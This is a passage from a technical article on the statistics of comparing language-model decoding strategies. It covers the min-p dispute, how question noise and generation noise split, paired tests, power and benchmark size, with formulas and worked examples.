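The full results make the gain look like luck. With the same base value, min-p scored 27.2% at temperature 0.7 and 27.7% at 1.5. The 12 min-p scores at temperatures from 0.3 to 2.0 average 28.6%, and a single score on 448 questions has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If all 12 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest of the 12 scores would average about 32%. Testing every setting on the same questions would lower that figure somewhat, but the best score is still close to what chance would produce.

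In a creative-writing test, the developers repeated the winning run, which is a rare check. A language model judged whether each sampler's text was better than text from basic sampling at temperature 1.0. Among nearly 40 runs, min-p at temperature 1.5 with a base value of 0.1 had the highest win rate, 56.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3.7 points. The same setting with a different seed won 52.9% of the time, which is within that interval but too close to 50% to show that min-p beats basic sampling.

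Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p had been tried with more than twice as many settings as top-p in this test, and over ten times as many as basic sampling. They also found selective reporting at temperature 1.0. The table in the min-p paper gave the higher of two scores for min-p (52.0% rather than 50.1%) but the lower of two for top-p (50.1% rather than 50.4%). The current version reports the higher score for both.

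### One test or twelve

The most instructive disagreement is about human ratings. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to read stories from each sampler and rate their quality and diversity from 1 to 10. Fifty-four participants remained after attention checks. The stories were generated at three temperatures and with two groups of settings, which Nguyen and colleagues call low and high diversity. In the original analysis, they combined all the ratings into one paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its standard error. The result was significant, and they concluded that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings".

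Most of the difference came from running top-p with a threshold of 0.1 in the low-diversity group, a poor choice because it nearly always leaves only the most likely token. The three stories in each set were therefore very similar, and at temperature 2.0 participants rated them 1.8 for diversity, against 6.9 for min-p. Averaged over both ratings and all temperatures, min-p's advantage was 3.2 points in the low-diversity group and 0.4 in the high-diversity group. The pooled test was valid for the average, but that mostly reflected a setting that Nguyen and colleagues later replaced.

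Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the high-diversity group, comparing min-p with top-p and with basic sampling, on quality and on diversity, at each temperature. (The original analysis had left out the scores for basic sampling, a third of the ratings collected.) Five of the 12 differences were significant at the 5% level.

Running many tests requires a stricter threshold. If a method has no effect, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one among m independent tests is

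1 − 0.95ᵐ

which is 46% for 12 tests and 98% for 80, the number of pairs in the USteer study. For 12 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0042. The total chance of a false positive then cannot exceed 12 × 0.0042, or 5%, however the tests are related. After this correction, only one difference was significant, min-p's advantage over basic sampling in quality at temperature 3.0.

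The correction is meant for deciding which individual differences can be trusted, not for testing whether min-p is better on average. Five significant results out of 12 are far more than the 0.6 that chance would produce on average, and all 12 differences favour min-p. If the differences were independent, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.0005. They aren't, because the same people rated all the stories and each min-p score appears in two comparisons, but the pattern still suggests that participants slightly preferred the min-p stories.

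A claim that a method wins in every setting needs another test. Schaeffer and colleagues used the intersection-union test, which requires every individual comparison to be significant. It needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because one failure is enough to reject the claim. The largest of the 12 p-values was 0.378, so the ratings did not show that min-p was consistently better. USteer would also fail this test, because none of its eight main gains is significant in an unpaired test. Its pooled gain with the Llama model supports a claim only about the average over these benchmarks.

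The ratings are also limited in a way no correction can address, because everyone read the same three stories for each combination of sampler and settings. Another three stories from the same sampler might have scored differently, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge for the diversity scores. Adding participants would not reduce this uncertainty, just as repeated runs do not reduce question noise.

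### The reply and later evidence

The developers of min-p answered mainly by revising their paper and running a new human study. In the November 2025 version, they state that min-p and top-p perform comparably at temperatures from 0 to 0.5, with differences within the margin of error. They defend comparisons at fixed temperatures by arguing that users commonly pick a temperature and keep it. This argument is fair for creative writing, where someone may want a high temperature for its own sake, but less convincing for GSM8K, where the aim is correct answers and a lower temperature gives more of them.

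Nguyen and colleagues also compared accuracy and diversity on GSM8K, trying 20 combinations of settings for each method. Min-p usually gave more diversity at a given accuracy. Because the methods were tuned equally, this result is relevant to the critics' main objection, but it concerns the trade-off between accuracy and diversity rather than accuracy alone, and it has no confidence intervals.

The new human study used software that applied the temperature before discarding tokens, as the developers had intended. The earlier software applied it afterwards, which weakened the effect of both min-p and top-p. Participants now read one complete story per condition, and top-p ran with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95. At temperature 3.0, min-p with a base value of 0.1 scored 5.8 for quality, while top-p at 0.9 scored 1.2. At temperature 1.0, with the same settings, min-p scored 7.6 and top-p scored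 6.7, while basic sampling scored 7.4.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p's clearest advantages occur at higher temperatures, where all samplers score worse, so someone who wants the best stories gains little from it. They also dispute min-p's diversity score at temperature 2.0. The paper reports 7.8, the highest in the study, but they calculate 5.8 from the published data. The November version still reports 7.8.

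Nguyen and colleagues cite *Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival sampler, as independent confirmation. They say it reproduced the gains on GPQA and GSM8K at medium and high temperatures, but those gains were never the main point of dispute. Later papers do not support a general advantage either. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues) describes top-k, top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature, and *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) warns that the best settings for a sampler can change with the task and the temperature. Both teams propose competing methods, so they have reasons to emphasise these faults, but this sensitivity to settings is why unequal tuning is misleading.

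The critique did not change the paper's standing at the conference. Schaeffer (2026) reports that the paper kept its review scores and oral presentation even after the developers withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, which reviewers had cited as evidence of its impact.

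## How much noise comes from the questions and how much from generation

Pairing reduces question noise and repeated runs reduce generation noise, so how much each helps depends on how large the two kinds of noise are. Researchers can measure both kinds of noise if they have several answers to each question.

### The split for one score

Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities. A single answer, scored 1 or 0, has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of this over all questions is the generation noise. The question noise is the variance of pᵢ itself, which equals the average of pᵢ² minus p̄². Adding the two gives

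(p̄ − average of pᵢ²) + (average of pᵢ² − p̄²) = p̄(1 − p̄)

The pᵢ² terms cancel, so the total noise depends only on the score, not on how much comes from the questions and how much from generation. A model that scores 50% might always answer the same half of the questions correctly and always miss the rest, so that all the noise comes from the questions. It could also have an even chance on every question, and then all the noise would come from generation. A single run gives an interval of the same width for either model. Averaging several runs would shrink the second model's interval towards zero but leave the first model's unchanged.

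If the model answers each question K times and the researcher averages the results, the variance of the score on n questions is

Var(score) = (question noise + generation noise / K) / n

Miller works through an example in which pᵢ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question noise is then 1/12 and the generation noise 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Averaging K answers multiplies the variance by

(1 + 2/K) / 3

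Two answers per question cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, which would make the interval 42% narrower.

On a small benchmark, the noise from the questions is still large after averaging many answers to each one. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) generated 512 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and resampled them to measure how much an average of k answers varies. With 16 answers per problem, the average still varied by several points, so the researchers report averages over 128. If a model scores 50%, and half the variance of a single answer's score comes from the questions and half from generation, averaging 128 answers per problem reduces the standard error from generation to 0.6 points, but the standard error from the questions is still 6.5 points.

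Question noise also depends on how many sources the questions come from. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured it on GSM-Symbolic, which produces variants of arithmetic problems from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, scores had a standard deviation of 2.65 points. The standard deviation rose to 9.24 points with ten problems from each of ten templates, because a model that can solve one variant of a template can usually solve the others.

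### The split for a paired difference

Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two strategies' probabilities of answering question i correctly. The variance of the difference on a single question splits in the same way:

Var(A − B) = Var(aᵢ − bᵢ) + average of [aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) + bᵢ(1 − bᵢ)]

The first term, the paired question noise, measures how unevenly the gain is spread over the questions. It would be zero for a strategy that raised the probability of a correct answer by three points on every question, even if some questions were much harder than others. The second term is the sum of the two strategies' generation noise, because their random choices are independent.

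In Miller's example, suppose aᵢ and bᵢ have a correlation of 0.5. The paired question noise is then 1/12 and the paired generation noise is 1/3, so generation causes four fifths of the variance of the difference, compared with two thirds for a single score. Averaging ten answers per question therefore reduces variance more in a paired comparison (72%) than for a single score (60%).

Measuring paired question noise from a few answers requires a correction. The average of five answers still contains a fifth of the generation noise, so two strategies with identical probabilities of a correct answer would seem to differ from question to question. Wang estimates this leftover noise and subtracts it. In a test with five answers per question on MATH500, the uncorrected estimate was about 70% too high, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions doesn't reduce this error, because the leftover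 noise raises the estimate on every question.

### Measurements on pairs of models

Wang measured these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of question-level results from many benchmarks. This "all-pairs comparison" calculates the paired standard error for every pair of models tested on the same questions. Where models answered each question several times, it also separates question noise from generation noise. The plots leave out pairs more than five standard errors apart, because the better model is already clear.

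Wang's rule of thumb, that the paired standard error is about equal to that of a single score, held for nearly all pairs on most benchmarks. Wang explains this with a beta distribution that puts most questions near pᵢ = 0 or pᵢ = 1. Under this distribution, half the variance of a single score comes from the questions and half from generation. When two models have the same probabilities, the question noise cancels in the paired difference, and the generation noise of the two models adds up to p̄(1 − p̄), the variance of one score.

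Wang also found that paired generation noise usually exceeds paired question noise. The MATH500 data include about 1,000 answers per question from each model. Question noise typically had less than half the standard error of generation noise, so it contributed less than a fifth of the total variance. Averaging enough answers per question would therefore cut the total standard error by more than half.

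The ratio was even lower, about one sixth, for the two versions of a coding model that started from the same point in training. Averaging 36 answers per task would reduce that standard error to roughly a quarter.

Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, show the combined effect of pairing and averaging. They are approximate, in percentage points, and apply to typical models that score about 50%.

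| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The questions and generation each contribute half of the variance, which explains the two middle rows. Averaging removes the generation noise, and pairing removes most of the noise from the questions. A researcher who does both needs a lead of three to seven problems instead of 18.

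### Why lowering the temperature does not help

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, even though it makes a model's answers more consistent. His example is a true/false test where pᵢ, the model's probability of answering question i correctly, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives the answer it considers more probable, so it is right on every question where pᵢ was above one half and wrong on every question where it was below.

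When the temperature drops from 1 to 0, the variance from generation falls from 1/6 to zero, but the variance from the questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total is therefore 1/4 at both temperatures. Averaging repeated answers to each question could reduce the total toward 1/12 at temperature 1, but not at temperature 0, where every repeat gives the same answer.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If pᵢ is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 at temperature 1, the expected score is 66.7%. At temperature 0 it rises to 75%, and the question noise grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

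Wang found a similar trade-off in real results on CRUXEval, a benchmark that tests whether models understand what short programs do. Generation noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same. Across benchmarks, generation noise tended to be larger than question noise at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. Wang mentions that the total does not stay steady at low temperatures for models that reason in writing before they answer. The models in the USteer study reason this way.

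### When temperature is the thing compared

Miller's warning doesn't apply when researchers want to know how temperature itself affects accuracy. They then have to run each strategy at its own temperature and accept the resulting noise.

In the first true/false example, greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 1 both have an expected score of 50%, but they differ on individual questions. Greedy decoding raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.6 to 1 where pᵢ is 0.6, and lowers it from 0.4 to 0 where pᵢ is 0.4. The variance of the paired difference is 1/12 from the questions plus 1/6 from generation. Averaging K sampled answers per question reduces the total to 1/12 + 1/(6K). Greedy decoding adds no generation noise, so only the sampled strategy needs repeated runs. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) used this design, with one greedy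 run and three runs of each sampled strategy on the same 50 questions per task.

Some strategies act like a lower temperature even when the temperature setting is the same. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that if a method concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens, sampling from the result resembles sampling the original model at a lower temperature. Greedy decoding avoids this problem because temperature doesn't affect which token ranks first.

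USteer concentrates probability in this way. Liu and colleagues report that at temperature 1.0, the Llama model chose its most probable token 81.1% of the time with USteer and 77.6% of the time without it. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 under standard decoding raised that rate to 83.7% and the CommonsenseQA score by 2.4 points. Interpolating between the two temperatures suggests that standard decoding would gain about 1.4 points if it chose the top token as often as USteer does at temperature 1.0. That could account for about 40% of USteer's 3.3-point gain at that temperature.

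Liu and colleagues argue that USteer is not equivalent to lowering the temperature, because answers get longer as temperature rises both with and without USteer. The 3.1-point gain under greedy decoding is better evidence, because it can't be a temperature effect.

Averaging sampled answers measures only the expected accuracy of a single answer. Wang imagines one model with a 60% chance of being right on every question and another with a 90% chance. Averaging would show a large, significant gap. But if each model answered many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score close to 100%. Researchers who expect users to combine several answers should also compare the strategies on their combined answers.

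### Two decoding strategies on one model

Most of Wang's pairs are different models or different checkpoints of one model. Two decoding strategies on one model should have less paired question noise, because the model's knowledge is the same in both runs. Few papers publish enough data to check this, but some from 2026 report paired intervals or discordant counts.

The most useful results come from *One Call Ahead* (Chen and Cai, 2026), which compares three schedules for speculative decoding, a way to speed up generation by drafting several tokens and then verifying them together. All three schedules are designed to leave the probability of every possible output unchanged, so they should be equally accurate, and any difference in their scores is noise. Chen and Cai calculated paired bootstrap intervals with one answer per question on both benchmarks below. The table compares two of the schedules,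 with half-widths in percentage points. The correlations are estimates based on the published scores and intervals.

| Model and benchmark | Half-width, greedy | Half-width, temperature 1 | Correlation, greedy | Correlation, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3B, GSM8K | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Nemotron 8B, GSM8K | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Nemotron 3B, MATH500 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
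| Nemotron 8B, MATH500 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 0.88 | 0.58 |

At temperature 1, the two schedules amount to two independent runs of the same strategy. The correlation between such runs equals the share of a single score's variance that comes from the questions. That share was between 44% and 66% here, close to Wang's even split. The correlation also limits how much pairing can reduce noise when answers are sampled, because a new strategy's scores are unlikely to correlate with the baseline's much more than two baseline runs correlate with each other.

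Under greedy decoding, the schedules differ only through rounding, and the paired intervals are about half as wide. This is a partial exception to Miller's argument, because lowering the temperature can make two similar strategies agree on more questions, which reduces the noise in their difference, even though it didn't reduce the noise in a single score in the true/false example. A comparison made this way applies only to greedy decoding.

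Chen and Cai drew 20 answers per problem on HumanEval and averaged the results, which narrowed the intervals for sampling. For the 3B model, the half-width was 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for one greedy answer. With a single sampled answer, it would have been about 6 points.

Even so, 5 of Chen and Cai's 48 accuracy intervals excluded zero. One of these was for a gain of 3.0 points on MATH500 under greedy decoding, and it ran from 0.8 to 5.2. Chen and Cai did not adjust the intervals for multiple comparisons, and a paper promoting one of these schedules as more accurate could have presented this gain as significant.

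An even split would also mean that the five-run intervals in the USteer study are too narrow. If half of the variance at temperature 1.0 came from generation, single runs on the 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions would have a standard deviation of about 1.0 point, and a five-run average would have a half-width of about 1.25 points. Liu and colleagues report half-widths of 0.38 for standard decoding and 0.32 for USteer. The noise could be that low if the model mostly switched between different wrong answers, but this seems unlikely. The 3.3-point gain would still be significant on these questions with the wider intervals.

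*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared a new sampling method with self-consistency, which takes the most common of several sampled answers, using five seeds on a fixed set of problems. The gain was 3.5 points with one seed and about 1.7 with each of the others. Because the problems were the same for every seed, the variation in this paired difference is generation noise.

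Strategies with different outputs agree less than Chen and Cai's schedules do under greedy decoding. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) compared two implementations of DoLa on 101 questions about images, using nine models. Depending on the model, exactly one implementation was correct on 0 to 13 of the questions, and the lowest correlation was about 0.66. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) compared constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens a model may choose, with another method on 198 GPQA questions. Constrained decoding scored 6.6 points higher. The paired interval, from 1.0 to 12.6, implies a correlation of about 0.55.

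Pairing can remove some generation noise if both strategies use the same sampled answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared two ways of choosing among the same eight sampled answers to each question: asking the model to pick the best and taking the most common. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, taking the most common answer scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on two mathematics benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the leads were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero with 150 questions per benchmark.

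*Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) also used one set of sampled answers to compare majority voting with a method that combines the reasoning behind them. Only one of the two methods was right on 92 questions, and on 63 of those it was the new method (p = 0.0005). The confidence interval for the average gain over five benchmarks was 0.14 to 1.15 points. The researchers caution that they used a single seed, so they did not measure stability across seeds. Resampling questions does include generation noise, provided the answers to different questions are independent, but it can't show how much of the total noise comes from generation.

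Under greedy decoding, USteer's lead on CommonsenseQA is significant only if the correlation is at least 0.39, and all of these same-model estimates are higher than that. Its lead on StrategyQA requires a correlation of at least 0.72, which is higher than the estimate for constrained decoding but lower than those for schedules that differ only through rounding.

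## How many questions a comparison needs

Pairing and averaging narrow the interval for a gain only up to a point, but adding questions can narrow it indefinitely. The same gain can therefore lead to different conclusions on benchmarks of different sizes.

### One gain at seven benchmark sizes

Suppose an old and a new strategy both score close to 50%, with the new one 3 points ahead. They differ in correctness on 20% of the questions, with only the new strategy correct on 11.5% and only the old one correct on 8.5%. In the table below, only the number of questions is varied. Widths are in percentage points, and z, the gain divided by its paired standard error, must exceed 1.96 for the gain to be significant at the 5% level.

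| Questions | Half-width of each score | 95% interval for the gain | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17.9 | −13.0 to +19.0 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 9.8 | −5.7 to +11.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 229 | 6.5 | −2.8 to +8.8 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 4.4 | −0.9 to +6.9 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | +0.2 to +5.8 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| 1,319 | 2.7 | +0.6 to +5.4 | 2.4 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | +1.8 to +4.2 | 4.8 | below 0.001 |

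With 229 questions, the size of StrategyQA, the gain is no larger than its standard error, but it is beyond reasonable doubt with 5,000. The gain first becomes significant in the paired test at about 850 questions, but the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap until about 4,300, so anyone who judges by overlap would call the gain unproven between those sizes.

A discordant share of 20% is realistic. Wang's rule of thumb implies about 25% for models that score 50% and about 20% for models that score 72%. At 50% accuracy, a 20% share corresponds to a correlation of 0.6, which is within the range of the same-model comparisons in the previous section.

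Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many questions because chance errors partly cancel. At 50% accuracy on 100 questions, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5, or 5 percentage points. On 400 questions, the standard deviation doubles to 10 answers, but that is only 2.5 points. A half-width of one point takes about 9,600 questions, and half a point takes more than 38,000.

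### Power and the minimum detectable difference

The table assumes an observed gain of exactly 3 points, but a strategy with a true gain of 3 points might show a gain of 6 on one set of questions and a loss of 1 on another. Power is the probability that a test will find a true difference of a given size significant. With a true gain of 3 points and 20% of questions discordant, power is 17% for 229 questions, 57% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000.

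The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. It is larger than the smallest significant difference, because if the true gain is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gain will fall below that threshold half the time. For the observed gain to exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true gain has to be 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in all, because 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Wang's figures for HumanEval in the previous section are smallest significant differences, so the corresponding minimum detectable differences are about 43% larger.

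Miller gives a formula for the number of questions that a paired comparison needs:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

- δ is the true difference that the researchers want to detect, written as a fraction (0.03 for 3 points).
- z_α/2 is set by the significance level, and is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test.
- z_β is set by the power, and is 0.84 for 80%.
- ω² is the paired question noise, the variance across questions of the difference between the two strategies' chances of answering correctly.
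- σ_A² and σ_B² are the generation noise of each strategy.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers that each strategy gives to every question.

Kotawala describes this formula as unpaired, but ω² already subtracts the covariance between the strategies. To find the minimum detectable difference for a benchmark of fixed size, researchers can solve the formula for δ:

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n)

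Miller first calculates how many questions are needed to detect a difference of 3 points. The calculation sets generation noise to zero, which is possible when each answer is a single token and researchers score the model by the probability it gives the right token. With ω² at 1/9, the result is 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.0009, or about 969 questions. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions.

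The value of 1/9 comes from the same slip that made Miller understate the benefit of pairing. The example's assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. The example also leaves out generation noise, which matters much more. Models that reason in writing can't be scored from one token's probability. If each strategy instead gives a single sampled answer under the same assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,600 questions. A benchmark of 1,000 questions is therefore too small for many of the comparisons in papers on decoding strategies.

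The second example has 198 questions, the same number as the GPQA Diamond science benchmark, and includes generation noise of 1/6 for each strategy. Miller reports that answering every question ten times instead of once reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. With ω² corrected to 1/12, the minimum falls from 12.9 points to 6.8. Both reductions are a little under half.

### A shortcut for right-or-wrong answers

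When each strategy answers every question once, the whole bracket in Miller's formula is almost equal to the discordant share, d. The minimum detectable difference is then approximately

2.8 × √(d / n)

If 20% of the questions are discordant, the smallest detectable difference is 8.3 points with 229 questions and 3.4 points with 1,319. Solving for n gives n ≥ 7.84 × d / δ², so detecting a 2-point difference at the same 20% takes about 3,900 questions. The next table applies this formula to other values. Its last row shows how many questions would be needed if the scores were independent and both strategies scored about 50%.

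| Discordant share | To detect 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 870 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,700 | 630 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,900 | 2,600 | 940 |
| 50% (independent) | 39,200 | 9,800 | 4,400 | 1,600 |

The number of questions needed is proportional to the discordant share, so a paired analysis at 20% is as precise as an unpaired one with 2.5 times as many questions. Liu and colleagues reported only separate intervals, so benchmark size only partly explains why their greedy comparisons were inconclusive.

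Even with pairing, their benchmarks are small for comparing decoding strategies. If exactly one of the two strategies is correct on 20% of the questions, the minimum detectable differences are 3.6 points for CommonsenseQA, 3.4 for GSM8K, 7.9 for AQuA and 8.3 for StrategyQA. New decoding strategies typically improve accuracy by one to five points, so a test on AQuA or StrategyQA will probably be inconclusive whether or not the strategy works.

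Raising the power from 80% to 90% requires about a third more questions. At 80% power, a Bonferroni correction for the ten pairs among five methods requires about 70% more, because the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.81.

*Music I Care About* (2026), which tests how well language models perceive music, estimated detectable differences by experiment. For each benchmark size, it tested several models on the same ten random subsets of questions and found the smallest gap that was significant for every pair of models. That gap was 30 points for 15 questions, 8 for 150 and 2 for 1,500. These figures are too optimistic for a single test, because each comparison used ten subsets. For one set of 150 questions, 20% of them discordant, the shortcut gives 10 points.

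The minimum detectable difference is useful for planning a comparison, but once the results are in, the interval for the gain is a better guide. An observed gap between 1.96 and 2.80 standard errors is significant even though it is below the minimum detectable difference. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design*, a tutorial with a calculator for these sizes, is therefore too strict when it says that a single run can't distinguish any reported gap below this value from zero.

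For finished comparisons, Kotawala proposes dividing the number of questions used by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. This ratio is about one half for the HellaSwag pair whose p-value was 0.049, so reliably detecting a true gap of that size would take around 20,000 questions instead of 10,042. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models have a ratio below one. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair the ratio gives the same information as the p-value. Calculating it also means treating the observed gap as the true gap, which is risky when a benchmark is small.

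### Why significant gains from small tests are too large

Low power has a second cost besides missed improvements. When a test is too small, the gains that do reach significance are mostly overestimates.

If 100 teams each tested the earlier strategy, whose true gain is 3 points, on their own 229 questions with 20% discordant, the standard error of the gain would be 2.9 points. A team would need to observe a gain of at least 5.8 points for significance, so a team that measured the gain accurately would fall short. About 17 teams would reach significance because they happened to draw favourable questions, and the gains they reported would average 7.4 points. If only those teams published, readers would think the gain was about two and a half times its true size.

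With 1,000 questions, 57 teams would find a significant gain, averaging 4.0 points. With 5,000, nearly all the teams would, and their gains would average 3.0 points. The exaggeration disappears because the threshold for significance falls well below the true gain.

Smaller true gains make the problem worse. If the true gain were 1 point, about six of the 100 teams with 229 questions would find a significant difference. Those differences would average 7 points in size, and one in six would favour the worse strategy.

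*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) applied this argument to research on language models. It adopted the statisticians' terms "Type-M error" for exaggerated magnitude and "Type-S error" for the wrong sign. In its example, a new model is truly 2 points better than the old one, and the two agree on 90% of questions. With 500 questions, the power is about 25%, and a significant result exaggerates the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1.

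They also examined published results on GLUE, then a standard set of language-understanding tasks. On MRPC, with 1,725 sentence pairs, papers that claimed a new record reported an average improvement of 0.63 points, while the estimated minimum detectable difference was 1.62. On WNLI, with 147 questions, the figures were 1.72 and 5.26. Only 46% of all the comparisons they collected had a predicted power of at least 80%. They had to estimate power and detectable differences because most of the papers had not published the question-level results needed to count disagreements.

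Card and colleagues checked their approach on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, using data from its maintainers on how often the submitted models agreed. From validation results, they estimated that 19 of 143 submissions had at least 80% power to show an improvement over the previous best model. On the test questions, 14 of those 19 (74%) showed one, about as many as expected.

A significant result from a small benchmark can overstate the gain. If a paired test found USteer's 4.8-point gain on StrategyQA significant, that would be evidence that steering helps there, but 4.8 points would probably overestimate how much. With about 31 discordant questions, the most at which the approximate test would find this gain significant, a lead one question smaller would not be significant. A second test on new questions would give a fairer estimate, because nobody would have selected its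 result for being large.

### More questions or more answers per question

Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between asking new questions and repeating old ones. Suppose each strategy can give T answers in total, K to each of T/K questions, and write σ² for the two strategies' generation noise combined. The variance of the paired difference is then

Var = (K × ω² + σ²) / T

Raising K can only increase this. If unused questions are available at no extra cost, it is always best to ask each one once.

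Miller's 198 questions show how much this matters. Ten answers to each question come to 1,980 answers per strategy and, with the corrected variances, a minimum detectable difference of 6.8 points. Spending the same 1,980 answers on different questions would bring it down to 4.1. Even an unlimited number of answers to the original 198 questions could not get it below 5.7. (This assumes that the new questions are independent of each other, which may not hold if they share a source.)

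Repeated answers make sense when new questions are expensive or unavailable. If writing a question costs c times as much as obtaining one answer to it from both strategies, the most efficient number of answers per question is

K = √(c × σ² / ω²)

In Miller's example σ²/ω² is 4, so if a new question costs 25 times as much as a pair of answers, the best choice is ten answers per question. When researchers have already used every question in an established benchmark, they can't add new ones. Repeated answers are then the only way left to reduce noise, and they do almost nothing with greedy decoding.

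Two studies seem to disagree about which kind of noise is more worth reducing. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance in accuracy estimates on MMLU. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and then, when none were left, varying the wording of the prompt. Wang found that generation noise usually exceeds question noise and recommends averaging over repeated generations.

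Messing estimated accuracy scores, which question difficulty affects in full, while Wang's finding concerns paired differences, where much of that effect cancels out.

Researchers can also repeat some questions more often than others. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between testing different tasks and repeating some of them, and uses disagreements between the repeats to bound the estimation error. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with 1,100 outputs for each of 16 model configurations, the median interval was 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling at the same confidence level. By the square-root rule, doubling the budget would narrow the interval by about as much. The benefit depends on the repeats mostly agreeing, so it should be smaller for strategies that sample at a high temperature.

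*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling only where the results are still uncertain. In an evaluation planned as ten answers to each of 200 questions, the framework removed 57% to 97% of the planned answers across nine settings and led to equivalent overall conclusions. It reduces the number of repeated answers needed but does not reduce question noise.

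### Small sets of very hard problems

Some researchers defend small benchmarks by arguing that their problems are too hard to solve by luck. A model can guess the right option on a multiple-choice test, but it is very unlikely to guess a working program or the answer to a competition problem.

Wang accepts this argument for important open problems, where one success is enough because its probability was close to zero beforehand. But for the same reason, every model will almost always score zero on a test made up of such problems, so the test can't show which is better. Once the models start to solve some of the problems, the ordinary arithmetic applies, because two equally good models will solve somewhat different subsets and one may score higher by chance.

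A year of AIME has 30 problems, and under the exact form of McNemar's test, a difference between two strategies can be significant only if one leads by at least six problems. If the old strategy solves none, the new one has to solve six, a gain of 20 points. Three solved problems against none would look like a clear improvement in a results table, but the p-value is 0.25.

Very low scores make the intervals somewhat narrower, because the strategies can differ on fewer questions. Even so, detecting an improvement from 5% to 10% with 80% power takes about 440 questions if the two strategies succeed independently, and still about 150 if the new strategy solves every question the old one did.

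In a steering experiment from *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, the interval for Olmo 3 32B's change in accuracy on AIME 2026 ran from −13.3 to +2.5 points and was about ten times as wide as the one for GSM8K. It was centred on a loss of more than five points. A loss that large would be a serious drawback, but the AIME results alone are not enough to show whether it is real.

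Human examiners can assess a candidate with a few hard problems because they look at how the candidate reached the answer. An interviewer can learn a lot from one long problem, including whether the candidate had memorised the solution. A benchmark that records only whether the final answer was right reduces thousands of tokens of reasoning to a single bit. Wang suggests that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, researchers will probably need to get more information from each question.

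## Whether the intervals are as reliable as they claim

All the comparisons so far rest on the assumption that 95% intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The actual percentage is called coverage. If coverage is only 80%, the intervals understate the uncertainty, and a gap between two of them is weaker evidence of a real difference than it seems.

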